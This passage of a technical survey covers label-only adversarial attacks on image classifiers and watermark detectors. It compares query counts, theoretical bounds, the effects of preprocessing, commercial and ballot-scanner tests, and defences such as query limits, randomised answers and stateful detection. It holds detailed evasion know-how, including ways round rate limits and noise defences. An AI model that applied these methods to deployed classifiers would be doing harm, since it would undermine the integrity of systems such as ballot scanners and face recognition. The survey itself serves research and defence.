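|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 2.2% | 10.2% | 24.0% | 40.8% | 250 to 500 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 6.3% | 9.0% | 22.7% | 40.6% | 250 to 500 |
| Sign-OPT | 11.4% | 13.6% | 14.4% | 15.7% | under 100 |
| Boundary Attack | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% | under 100 |

Sign-OPT leads at 100 queries and HopSkipJump comes last, but at 1,000 queries HopSkipJump leads. Judged by the typical number of queries per success, the original Boundary Attack is among the fastest, although it fails on 91% of the images. (The last column is rough. Some success rates dip slightly as the budget grows, so each budget was probably a separate run.)

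Ranking the attacks by mean distance gives yet another order. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, attacked a ResNet-18 and got 3.6 for HopSkipJump, 4.6 for the Boundary Attack and 5.7 for Sign-OPT, which reverses the last two. They tuned the settings of every attack, which usually shortened the distance by a factor of about 1.5, and in one case by 15. The best and worst of these three attacks differ by a factor of only 1.6, so poorly chosen settings can easily reverse a ranking.

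### The floor set by one bit per query

A query yields at most one bit, so $k$ answers can lead the attacker to at most $2^k$ different final images. This puts a floor under any attack that assumes nothing about the normal. Suppose the boundary is flat and every direction is equally likely to be the normal. If the attacker wants to finish within twice the shortest distance, the perturbation must point within 60° of the normal. The directions within an angle $\theta$ of a given one make up a fraction of roughly $(\sin\theta)^N$ of all directions, so a good chance of success takes at least about

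$$N \log_2 \frac{1}{\sin\theta}$$

queries. For 150,528 pixel values, that is about 31,000 queries to get within twice the shortest distance and 1,100 to get within ten times.

Random probes come fairly close to this floor. Getting within ten times the shortest distance requires a cosine of 0.1 with the normal, and perpendicular random probes reach that after about 2,400 queries, not counting bisection. When the cosine is small, random probes need about 2.2 times as many queries as the floor, so choosing queries more cleverly can save little by itself. Large savings require advance knowledge of the normal, for example that it lies mostly in the low spatial frequencies or that it resembles the gradient of another network.

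### Guarantees for linear and convex classifiers

The first formal analysis of the problem for classifiers concerned spam filters. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) consider an attacker who has one message the filter blocks and one it lets through, and wants to change the blocked message as little as possible to get it past the filter. The size of the change is a weighted sum of the absolute changes to the message's features, which is the L1 distance when all weights are equal.

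For a linear classifier with $N$ continuous features, the attacker replaces the features of the blocked message one at a time with those of an allowed message. The label flips after at most $N$ queries, which shows that the last feature replaced affects the label. Bisection on that feature brings the message close to the boundary, and one line search for each remaining feature measures its relative weight. The attacker then changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. The resulting message costs at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum, for any $\varepsilon$ the attacker chooses, and the number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

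Lowd and Meek also give an example in which no method works efficiently. A classifier over yes-or-no features lets exactly two messages through. It blocks everything else. The attacker has one of the two, and the other is much closer to the message they want to send. They can find it only by luck or by trying an exponential number of combinations.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the guarantees to two-class classifiers in which one class is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. If the original's class is convex, the attacker can test the $2N$ inputs that differ from the original in a single value by a fixed amount, up or down. These inputs are the corners of an L1 ball around the original. If every corner keeps the original label, so does the whole ball, because the class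 is convex, and there is no adversarial example within that distance. If a corner flips, it is an adversarial example at that distance. The attacker can then use bisection on the size of the ball to approximate the smallest L1 distance at which the label changes.

Let $L$ be the number of bisection steps needed to bring the upper and lower bounds on the cost within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of each other. If the cost lies between 0.1 and 60 and the attacker accepts a cost up to 10% above the minimum, $L$ is 7. The table gives the order of magnitude of the number of queries.

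| Classifier | Cost | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Lowd and Meek's method | L1 | $L \cdot N$ |
| Original's class convex (includes linear) | L1 | $L + \sqrt{L}\,N$, and never guaranteed with fewer than the larger of $N$ and $L$ |
| Wanted class convex | L1 | $N^5$, ignoring logarithms |
| Original's class convex | L2 | can be exponential in $N$ |

For a colour photograph, $N^5$ is about $8 \times 10^{25}$, so "polynomial" doesn't always mean practical.

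An example explains the last row, which seems odd because L2 is the usual distance for images. Suppose the region of images in the original's class is a ball of radius 1.1 centered on the original, with one slice cut off by a flat face at distance 1. The nearest boundary point is the middle of that face. A query inside the ball detects the cut only if it lands in the missing slice, and even with just 100 pixel values, fewer than one in $10^{38}$ directions from the original lead there. Corner tests help much less here than for L1, because the largest L2 ball that fits inside an L1 ball has a radius $\sqrt{N}$ times smaller, or 388 times smaller for a photograph.

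None of these guarantees carries over to deep networks. A network's decision regions may not be convex or even connected, so even if every query in a ring keeps the original label, the images between them may not. Nelson and colleagues also let the attacker query any point in the space, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 255.

The lower bounds don't carry over to real systems either. They mean only that some classifier in the family requires that many queries, and a particular trained network may require far fewer. They also apply to an attacker who wants a nearly minimal perturbation, so one who only needs to get within a fixed distance may need many fewer queries.

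### A bound that depends on how the classifier was trained

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) derives a bound on the number of queries from the attacker's uncertainty about the boundary. The attacker knows the task and the learning algorithm, has unlimited computing power, and lacks only the training data and any random choices made in training. The attacker makes all the queries first, then commits to a rule for perturbing every possible input. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge could cause.

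Suppose that no single rule works against more than a fraction $p$ of the classifiers that training could have produced. An attacker who may fail with probability $\kappa$ then needs at least

$$\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{p}$$

queries. This is again the argument from one bit per answer, because the attacker has to pick out the right rule from many. If $p$ is $2^{-1000}$, about 1,000 queries are necessary.

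Głuch and Urbanke prove on an artificial two-dimensional task that the number of queries an attack needs against a nearest-neighbour classifier grows in proportion to the size of the training set. Such a classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby examples, and an attacker who learns one stretch learns little about the next. For networks with quadratic units on another artificial task, they argue for a bound proportional to the number of dimensions. They suspect that linear classifiers and neural networks may be far less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers.

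The bound applies to an attack on all inputs together. A label-only attack on one photograph only needs to find the boundary near that photograph, so it can succeed with far fewer queries without contradicting the theory. The number of queries it needs on a trained network still has to be measured by experiment.

### Counts on undefended networks

In 2025 and 2026, the best untargeted attacks, such as ADBA-md and the one by Liu and colleagues, needed hundreds of queries per image to succeed within a moderate L∞ limit. Reaching a small L2 distance takes thousands of queries. Targeted attacks are harder still. With 5,000 queries, GuidedRay failed on most ImageNet images in the targeted setting, even at a limit that allows plainly visible changes.

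Vision transformers don't seem to be harder to attack in general. In the untargeted tests that included ARS-OPT, HopSkipJump found adversarial images slightly closer to the originals on the Swin Transformer than on the convolutional Inception-v4. QEBA, which probes only a subspace, did much worse on the transformer, so the usual subspaces of smooth patterns may suit convolutional networks better.

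### What a substitute model saves

Park and colleagues' attack, SQBA, starts from an adversarial image computed on a substitute model. In each round it computes several gradients on the substitute and follows the one that leads closest to the original image while keeping an acceptable label. When this stops helping, it switches to HopSkipJump's random probes.

| Target | Best attack without a substitute, 100 queries | SQBA, 100 queries | Best attack without a substitute, 1,000 queries | SQBA, 1,000 queries |
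|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 11.4% | 65.5% | 40.8% | 80.9% |
| EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet | 5.5% | 33.8% | 24.6% | 55.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 38.4% | 60.5% | 82.0% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 26.8% | 72.0% | 85.6% | 97.6% |

On both ImageNet networks, SQBA succeeded more often with 100 queries than any attack without a substitute model did with 1,000. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, HopSkipJump needed more than 500 queries to match what SQBA achieved with 100.

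Much of this head start may be ordinary transfer, in which the substitute's first image already fools the target or nearly does. The comparison includes no attack that uses transfer alone, so it can't show how much the queries added. A substitute also helps only if the attack uses it well. The Biased Boundary Attack in the first table used the same ResNet-18 substitute as SQBA but succeeded on only 6.3% of images with 100 queries.

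The substitutes here were trained for the same task on the same public data set as the target. An attacker facing a private system may have nothing comparable, and in the Prior-OPT experiments described earlier, the benefit disappeared when the substitute and target had very different designs.

### Adversarially trained networks

In adversarial training, the operator uses gradients to make adversarial examples and trains the network to label them correctly. Park and colleagues attacked two CIFAR-10 networks trained this way. The table shows success with 1,000 queries.

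| Target | Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | HopSkipJump | 60.5% | 22.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Sign-OPT | 32.1% | 9.5% |
| ResNet-18 | SQBA with GoogLeNet | 79.2% | 22.5% |
| MobileNet-V2 | HopSkipJump | 85.6% | 27.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | Sign-OPT | 68.9% | 13.5% |
| MobileNet-V2 | SQBA with Inception-v3 | 95.6% | 31.9% |

The advantage of a substitute nearly disappears, probably because the gradients of an ordinary network point in different directions from those of an adversarially trained one.

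Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the training images, so the shortest perturbation that changes the label becomes longer. Hiding the scores leaves the boundary where it was. On a flat boundary, an attack needs the same number of queries to get from 40 times the shortest distance to twice the shortest distance, whether that distance is 0.5 or 2. But it ends at a distance of 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. If the attacker can accept a distance of at most 1.5, no number of queries will help in the second case, because the shortest distance to the boundary is 2.

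Park and colleagues' figures alone can't separate the effect of the limited query budget from the effect of the boundary having moved. HopSkipJump's success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-18 was still rising, from 16.5% at 750 queries to 22.1% at 1,000, so some of the failures were due to the budget. Measuring how far the boundary has moved requires a much larger budget or an attack that uses gradients.

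Adversarial training reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93% to 67%. Park and colleagues attacked only pictures that the network had labelled correctly. Out of 100 pictures, the ordinary network would therefore still label about 37 correctly after HopSkipJump's 1,000 queries, and the adversarially trained one about 52. Adversarial training thus leaves about 15 more pictures correctly labelled under attack, but 26 fewer when nobody is attacking.

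### Resizing, cropping and compression

Most published tests send images straight to the network. A deployed system usually crops, resizes or compresses them first, and the attacker doesn't see this step. Sitawarin and colleagues measured its effect on a ResNet-18. The table gives mean L2 distances for untargeted HopSkipJump when the attacker ignores this step and when the attacker accounts for it.

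| Step before the network | Attacker ignores it | Attacker allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round colours to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Cropping discards the attacker's changes at the edges of the picture. Nearest-pixel resizing discards much more, because it keeps only about one pixel in 21. A random probe changes every pixel, but the discarded ones don't affect the label, so changing them only adds noise to the estimate. The attacker is in effect working with 21 times as many dimensions. By the flat-boundary formula, the same number of probes should then leave the image $\sqrt{21}$, or 4.6, times as far away, which matches the measured ratio of 16.5 to 3.6. Reaching the smaller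 distance would take about 21 times as many probes.

Rounding and compression waste queries in another way. Rounding to 4 bits leaves steps of 17 levels, so most small changes vanish before the image reaches the network, and the attacker learns nothing from those queries. But rounding can help an attacker who accounts for it, because a tiny change that pushes a value past a rounding threshold becomes a change of 17 levels. This may be why 3.1 and 1.5 are below the 3.6 for the bare network.

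The losses look larger in L2 distance than they would to a viewer. A distance of 16.5 in a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and a distance of 3.6 in one of 224 by 224 both amount to a typical change of 2.4 levels per value. With nearest-pixel resizing, the informed attacker's real gain is leaving 20 of every 21 pixels untouched.

When the step is cropping or resizing, the informed attacker works on the small image that the network receives, then computes the nearest full-sized image that the step reduces to it. For rounding and compression, the attacker first applies the step to each probe and uses the change that remains. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, by Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), had already presented a label-only attack that exploits resizing, and reported that most defences for that step fail against it.

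Sitawarin and colleagues guess which step a system uses, then test the guess. They first find two images that differ by one level in one pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any further change to the images is likely to change at least one of the labels. They then alter both images in ways that should have no effect if the guess is right. If the labels stay the same over repeated trials, they accept the guess.

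In tests through the public interface of the model-hosting site Hugging Face, on ten randomly chosen ImageNet models per experiment, an attacker needed an average of 52 queries to identify a crop, 70 to identify the JPEG quality, and 49 to identify the resizing method from a list of common ones. Without the list, identifying the resizing method took 632 queries. The attacker needs to do this only once and can then attack any number of images.

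A chain of several preprocessing steps remains a serious obstacle. When the system resized, cropped and then compressed the image, a targeted QEBA attack ended at a mean distance of 283 if it didn't account for these steps and 154 if it did. A distance of 154 is a typical change of 22 levels per value, compared with 13 for the same attack on the network without preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues' claim that informed attacks recover their full strength therefore holds for cropping and nearest-pixel resizing, but not for every realistic chain.

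### Tests outside the laboratory

Brendel and colleagues ran the earliest direct test on a commercial service, using Clarifai's models. Their attack succeeded on chosen pictures, but they gave no success rate. The survey *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) lists attacks on Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API, and a successful test on Google Cloud Vision by Andrew Ilyas and co-workers. Li and colleagues attacked commercial face-recognition services with QEBA, and in 2026 Liu and colleagues reported that their attack did better than its competitors on commercial services too. These results show that an attack can succeed on a real service with label-only access. They provide much less evidence about how often attacks succeed, because services change and researchers can test only a few images on them.

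Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, built a physical test instead. Their classifiers label 40-by-50-pixel greyscale images of ballot bubbles as filled in or not. Machine learning has been proposed for American elections but isn't yet fully part of them, and the study is meant as an early warning. It reports the share of images that CaiT, a transformer, still labelled correctly after each attack.

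| Attack | What the attacker sees | Limit | Still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA | Labels | L∞, 16 levels | 49.4% |
| RayS | Labels | L∞, 16 levels | 49.8% |
| Square Attack | Scores | L∞, 16 levels | 50.0% |
| SurFree | Labels | L2, distance 2 | 100% |
| Substitute trained on the target's labels | Labels | L∞, 16 levels | 100% |

Seeing the scores gave the attacker no advantage here. Three attacks all stopped at about half, which would make sense if they could turn one kind of bubble into the other but not the reverse. SurFree's failure is weaker evidence, because changing all 2,000 pixels by 16 levels gives an L2 distance of 2.8, more than SurFree was allowed. The substitute, a convolutional network called VGG11, did not help against the transformer, which again fits the difficulty of transferring attacks between different designs.

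Acharya and colleagues then printed and scanned 20,000 adversarial examples. The label-only attacks lost more strength on paper than attacks that use the model's gradients. This may be because their images stop just across the decision boundary, and printing and scanning change every pixel a little. Success in the digital test is therefore a poor guide to success at a polling station.

### Would a real attacker bother?

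One objection to this work is that attackers have simpler methods. The phishing pages described earlier needed only cropping, masking or blurring. An attacker who needs just one picture to get through, and doesn't care how it looks, can try a dozen crude edits before a label-only attack finishes its first estimate of the normal. The objection is convincing for such attackers, and studies that count only imperceptible changes probably underestimate how easily they succeed.

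An attacker needs a small perturbation when a person also looks at the image. In Acharya and colleagues' scenario, the attacker prints a faint pattern in the bubble of a favoured candidate, because a visible mark would alert the voter. If the voter leaves the contest blank, the classifier counts a vote for that candidate. If the voter chooses the opponent, the classifier detects two filled bubbles, and the vote may be thrown out. This attacker needs control of a ballot printer as well as query access to the classifier. Anyone with both already has extensive access to the election system, and protecting the printer is arguably more urgent than protecting the classifier.

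The objection also used to rest on the number of queries needed, but that part has weakened. The Boundary Attack took 1.2 million passes per image, which made it an unlikely tool for a criminal. An attack that needs only a few hundred queries is practical for anyone the operator allows to send that many.

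## Query limits and noisy answers as defences

A label-only attack needs many answers, and most of them must be right. An operator can therefore limit how many queries each user may send or make some of the answers random.

### What a daily limit achieves

Each answer reveals at most one bit, so limiting queries limits how fast an attacker can learn about the boundary. The table shows how long several attacks would take if a service allowed 1,000 queries per account per day.

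| Attack on one image | Queries | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA-md, average success on ResNet-50 | 686 | under a day | under a day |
| An attack of 2,000 queries | 2,000 | 2 days | under a day |
| HopSkipJump with a large budget | 20,000 | 20 days | 2 days |
| Brendel and colleagues' illustrated run | 200,667 | 201 days | 20 days |
| Boundary Attack, average on ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 3.3 years | 4 months |

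This limit would have been a serious obstacle in 2018, but it barely slows the best recent attacks. The limit works better if the operator also replaces the model periodically. A new model has a different boundary, so an attack that takes 201 days may have to start again several times, while one that takes two days probably won't.

A cap on the total number of queries is stricter than a daily limit, because an attacker can't get around it by waiting. In the tests of CGBA on ResNet-50, a cap of 1,000 queries instead of 20,000 would leave the attacker with a perturbation ten times as large. But the typical change would still be only 4 levels per pixel value. An attacker with a good substitute model may also need only about 100 queries.

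The BOWS contest shows that the effect of a query limit depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. At the original limit of 40 queries a day, Westfeld's 100,000 queries would have taken almost seven years per picture from one internet address, compared with 33 days at the later limit of 3,000. Craver and colleagues needed only dozens of queries to work out the watermarking method, which would take a day or two even at 40 a day.

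An operator can also slow down each answer. In *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (2005), Venkatesan and Jakubowski suggested adding a delay of, for example, 0.1 seconds to a watermark detector. An honest user would hardly notice, but an attacker who had to guess 32 signs at once would need up to $2^{32}$ queries, which would take over 13 years. Westfeld's 100,000 queries would still take under three hours, so the delay stops only attacks that are already nearly impractical.

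Charging for queries has a similar weakness. If a service charged $1 per 1,000 images, the average ADBA-md attack would cost 69 cents and the 200,667-query run about $201.

Limits also affect honest users, and often more than attackers. A picture agency with 50,000 photographs to check would wait 50 days at 1,000 a day. If the service raises the limit for paying customers, an attacker can pay for the higher limit too. A limit per IP address, as in BOWS, penalises people who share an address. An office of 200 people sharing one address would get five queries each per day. An attacker can easily divide an attack among accounts unless the operator can tell that the queries belong together.

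### Restricting who may query

An operator can also refuse access to everyone except a few approved users. This wasn't possible for early watermark detectors, because copy protection required a detector in every player. Mansour and Tewfik, in *Secure Detection of Public Watermarks with Fractal Decision Boundaries*, give the example of a DVD player that checks for a watermark before playing a film. Its owner can query the detector without limit and has no account that could be blocked.

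The patent *Device for optically scanning a record carrier*, which describes a watermark detector, notes that a tamperproof box hides the algorithm and its settings but still gives answers. *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, by Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, reports that some proposed cryptographic detectors prove their yes-or-no decision without revealing anything else, but the blind Newton attack still succeeds because it needs only that decision.

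The operator of a detector on a server can stop outsiders from querying it, but some watermarks are meant to let the public check whether a picture is AI-generated. Anyone who can check a picture can also test altered versions of it. Limiting access to, say, journalists or researchers reduces the number of possible attackers, but the public then has to rely on those people. One dishonest or careless user may still be enough for an attack, since a single sensitivity map can work for every picture with the same mark.

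### Bisection with unreliable answers

Bisection is vulnerable to errors because it never returns to the half it has discarded. In the earlier example, the two images are 60 apart and the label changes at a blend of 0.63. The first query, at 0.5, should fail. If the classifier wrongly gives it a passing label, the attacker searches between 0 and 0.5, where every blend fails. The search converges on 0.5, and the image the attacker keeps still has its original label. If the error instead comes at the second query, at 0.75, the search converges on that blend, which is adversarial but 7.2 further from the original than necessary.

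Late errors matter much less, since a wrong answer to the tenth query moves the result by at most 0.06. Early errors are fairly easy to notice because they make all the later answers the same. An attacker who gets nine identical answers in a row can query the other end of the interval again. Without such checks, even a low error rate is a problem. If 5% of answers are wrong, only 42% of 17-step searches and 26% of 26-step searches contain no error.

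The simplest remedy is to repeat each query and take a majority vote. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. For an odd number $n$ of repeats, the vote is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}(1-e)^k e^{n-k}.$$

At a 40% error rate, the attacker needs 67 queries for a majority vote that is right at least 95% of the time (67 queries give 95.2%, and 65 give 94.9%). A 17-step search needs more than 67 queries per step to be equally reliable, because all 17 votes have to be right.

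| Error rate | Repeats for one answer that is 95% reliable | Queries for a 17-step search that is 95% reliable | Approximate minimum for any search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 10% | 3 | 119 | 32 |
| 20% | 7 | 289 | 61 |
| 40% | 67 | 3,145 | 585 |

The last column comes from information theory. An answer with a 40% error rate carries 0.029 bits, and locating the crossing to one part in $2^{17}$ takes 17 bits. Voting is wasteful because it uses the same number of queries at every step, even when the answers so far already make it very likely that the crossing is in one half of the interval.

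*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) comes closer to this minimum with a version of HopSkipJump for unreliable classifiers. The attack models the probability of the original label as an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images. It keeps a running estimate of the curve's centre, its steepness and the background error rate, and always queries the blend whose answer is expected to improve these estimates most. The search stops when continuing would use more queries than it would save in the next step, which estimates the normal.

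An attacker can estimate the boundary's normal from noisy labels without repeating each probe and taking a majority vote. The estimate is an average of the probe directions, weighted by their labels. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, the part of this average that points along the normal is multiplied by $1-2e$, and the attacker can compensate by sending $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many different probes. At a 40% error rate, this takes 25 times as many queries, while a vote on every probe would take 67 times as many.

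Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, with a classifier that returned a random wrong label for a fixed share of queries. The table shows the median perturbation.

| Labels changed at random | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump with three votes per query | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

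With 10% of labels wrong, PopSkipJump used about 37% more queries than ordinary HopSkipJump and found perturbations a sixth as long. With 5% wrong, repeating each query three times and taking the majority label almost restored HopSkipJump's performance, but this took more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump. Random wrong labels are a bad trade-off for the operator, because one honest user in ten gets a wrong label while an informed attacker needs only about a third more queries. A better defence would make answers unreliable only near the boundary, where attackers send many queries and honest users send few.

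### Randomised watermark detectors

Linnartz and van Dijk proposed randomising a detector's answers as a defence in 1998, in the paper that also analysed the sensitivity attack. Their detector has two thresholds, $y_1$ and $y_2$. It always returns no when the correlation score $y$ is below $y_1$ and yes when it is above $y_2$. Between the thresholds it returns a random answer, with yes becoming more likely as the score rises.

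*Device for optically scanning a record carrier* compares several ways of choosing the probability. A fair coin toss throughout the band is weak, because an attacker who gradually damages a marked picture gets the first no soon after passing $y_2$. A straight line from 0 to 1 is better, and the inventors report that the best curve is a raised cosine:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{y-y_1}{y_2-y_1}\right).$$

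A calculation supports this choice. How much an answer reveals about the score depends on $P'^2/\big(P(1-P)\big)$, where $P'$ is the slope of the curve. With the straight line, this quantity grows without limit towards the ends of the band. With the raised cosine, it is constant across the band. For a band of width 1, the constant is $\pi^2$, and no curve from 0 to 1 can keep the quantity below $\pi^2$ throughout.

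Suppose changing one pixel moves the score by 1% of the band's width. In the middle of the band, raising the pixel gives a yes 51.6% of the time and lowering it 48.4%. Telling these apart with 95% confidence takes about 2,700 queries, whereas an ordinary detector would reveal the sign of the pixel's effect in one or two. This fits the claim that the detector increases the attacker's work by orders of magnitude. But, as Mansour and Tewfik point out, the work still grows only in proportion to the number of pixels.

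An attacker can avoid most of the extra work by changing all the pixels at once. In a picture of 262,144 pixels, random changes up and down mostly cancel, but together they typically move the score 512 times as much as a single change. That is about five times the width of the band, so few of the answers are random. On a flat boundary, about 1.1 million such probes would give each sign with 95% reliability, compared with about 700 million queries for the pixel-by-pixel method.

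The patent also addresses repeated queries. An attacker who sends the same picture 100 times and gets 90 yeses knows roughly where its score lies in the band. To prevent this, the defence computes the random number from the picture itself, for example from the sum of its pixel values, so that the same picture always gets the same answer. This also spares honest users from inconsistent results. But changing one pixel by one level produces a new random number and leaves the score almost unchanged, so the attacker can send 100 nearly identical pictures instead. Random probes already differ from one another, so they get around the defence without this step.

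Venkatesan and Jakubowski's detector randomises the score in another way, by computing the correlation on many random subsets of the marked coefficients and taking the median. Their test used 500 subsets, each with 1.25% of the coefficients. An attacker who sets ten coefficients to huge values with the correct signs can push the overall correlation above the threshold, but only about 12% of the subsets contain any of those ten, so the median hardly moves. With 32 correct guesses, the median reached the threshold, and the attack succeeded fully only with 64 to 128.

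An attacker who starts from a picture with no watermark has to guess dozens of signs at once, which takes an exponential number of queries. The standard attack instead starts from a damaged marked picture that is already at the threshold, where changing one coefficient can slightly change the probability of a yes. *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks* (El Choubassi and Moulin, 2009) gives a general procedure for reducing a randomised detector to an equivalent deterministic one. The randomised detector has the same weaknesses as the deterministic one and detects the mark somewhat less accurately.

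Mansour and Tewfik tried to avoid randomness by making the boundary jagged. Their detector computes one correlation for the even-numbered samples and another for the odd-numbered ones. On a plot of the two, marked pictures cluster around (1, 1) and unmarked ones around (0, 0). A straight line would normally separate the clusters. The detector instead uses a fractal curve, which bends at every scale and so has no tangent for an attacker to measure. They report that detection is nearly as accurate as with a straight line if the bends are small.

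However, small bends also give little protection. Tondi and colleagues object that an attacker can use the curve's envelope, the smooth line just beyond the furthest bends. The straight line is 0.71 from the centre of the marked pictures. If the bends reach 0.25 to either side, crossing the envelope takes a perturbation 35% longer than crossing the line, and the attacker does not need to know the exact curve. Tondi and colleagues also say that averaging defeats random boundaries too, and that complicated boundaries usually reduce the detector's accuracy.

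### Noise added to a classifier

The simplest version of this defence adds a little random noise to every image before labelling it. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, claim that this can neutralise most query-based attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that the result depends on how large the defender's noise is relative to the attacker's probes, and that earlier work had overestimated how well small noise works by ignoring this.

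The label-only case shows why the ratio matters. Let $\nu$ be the standard deviation of the noise that the defender adds to each pixel value, and $\mu$ that of the attacker's random changes. On a flat boundary, the attacker needs

$$1 + \frac{\nu^2}{\mu^2}$$

times as many probes to estimate the normal equally well. With $\nu = 0.02$, or about 5 of 255 levels, HopSkipJump's default probes are so small that this factor is nearly a billion at a distance of 40. An attacker who raises $\mu$ to 0.02 needs only twice as many probes as without the noise. The drawback is that each probe of a large photograph is then 7.8 long, and the boundary may curve over that distance.

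Noise harms bisection less than it harms the estimate of the boundary's normal. An image 0.005 from a flat boundary has a 40% chance of getting the wrong label, but at 0.033 the chance is only 5%. The early steps of a search, where errors do the most damage, usually test images farther from the boundary, so they usually get correct answers.

In their main tests, Qin and colleagues used attacks that rely on the model's scores. The table shows how often three of these attacks failed against a ResNet-50 classifying ImageNet photographs, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. The attackers adjusted their probe sizes and could average the answers to repeated queries.

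| Defence | Accuracy without attack | NES fails | Bandit fails | Square fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Noise of 0.05, after fine-tuning on noisy images | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

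The last column matters most because an attacker can choose the best method. Noise of 0.02 lowers accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, but the Square attack still succeeds on about 90% of images. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 13 points and stops only slightly more of these attacks. Combining the two defences works clearly better than using either alone, but lowers accuracy by nearly 17 points.

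Averaging repeated queries helped some attacks much more than others. With the total fixed at 10,000 queries, sending each image ten times reduced the Square attack's failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1%. The NES failure rate rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because the repeats left fewer queries for moving the image. Even with ten times the budget, NES failed on 69.1% of images. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect. In this test, however, the NES probes were only a twentieth as large as the noise, and ten repeats are too few to offset that difference. On CIFAR-10, when the probes and the noise were both 0.01, NES almost never failed.

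Some defences add much more noise and have the operator return the most common label over many noisy copies of the image. This can guarantee that no L2 perturbation below a certain length changes the label. But Qin and colleagues point out that classifying so many copies places a heavy load on the server, and that the vote may help the attacker, who receives answers with the noise already averaged out.

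Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add noise to the network's hidden layers rather than to its input. Against attacks such as RayS, the noise is most likely to reverse an answer when the distance to the boundary in a new direction is close to the shortest found so far. A reversed answer makes the attacker reject a slightly better direction or accept a slightly worse one. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the hidden layers became more sensitive relative to the input after one step towards an adversarial example, so the defence should get stronger as an attack proceeds.

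The analysis assumes that the noise leaves the network's average output unchanged. Under its definition of success, every adversarial example for the original network then still works against the randomised one, so the defence can only make such examples harder to find. The label-only tests used RayS and SignFlip, neither of which was designed for unreliable answers.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested several existing randomised defences with PopSkipJump, an attack designed for noisy answers. It performed as well on the defended classifiers as HopSkipJump did on the same classifiers without the defence. They concluded that the randomness added almost no robustness to label-only attacks.

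## Detecting an attack from its queries

Query limits and noisy answers affect every user, while a stateful detector tries to identify the attacker. It stores past queries and looks for signs of an attack across them, because a single query rarely reveals an attack. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) point out in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that recognising adversarial examples one image at a time has proved difficult.

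The case for detection rests on four premises:

1. A label-only attack needs many queries close to the decision boundary.
2. These queries resemble one another, or lie on lines between two images.
3. Honest users rarely send such queries.
4. The service can tell which queries belong together.

If all four hold, the operator can notice an attack before it succeeds.

### Exceptions to the premises

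A transfer attack needs no queries, so there is nothing to detect until the finished image arrives. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore pair their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples computed on several other networks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of a simple transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. An attacker who will accept any misclassified picture doesn't need an attack, because a classifier that is 92% accurate already gets about one ordinary picture in 13 wrong.

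Other attackers need only a few queries, but a short attack can still be detected. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) kept only ten evenly spaced queries from each recording of a full attack. Their detector still recognised 91% of the HopSkipJump attacks, but only 48% of the Boundary Attack runs. With 50 queries, it recognised 100% and 89%, respectively. These figures are only a rough guide, because a real ten-query attack might look quite different from ten queries sampled from a long one.

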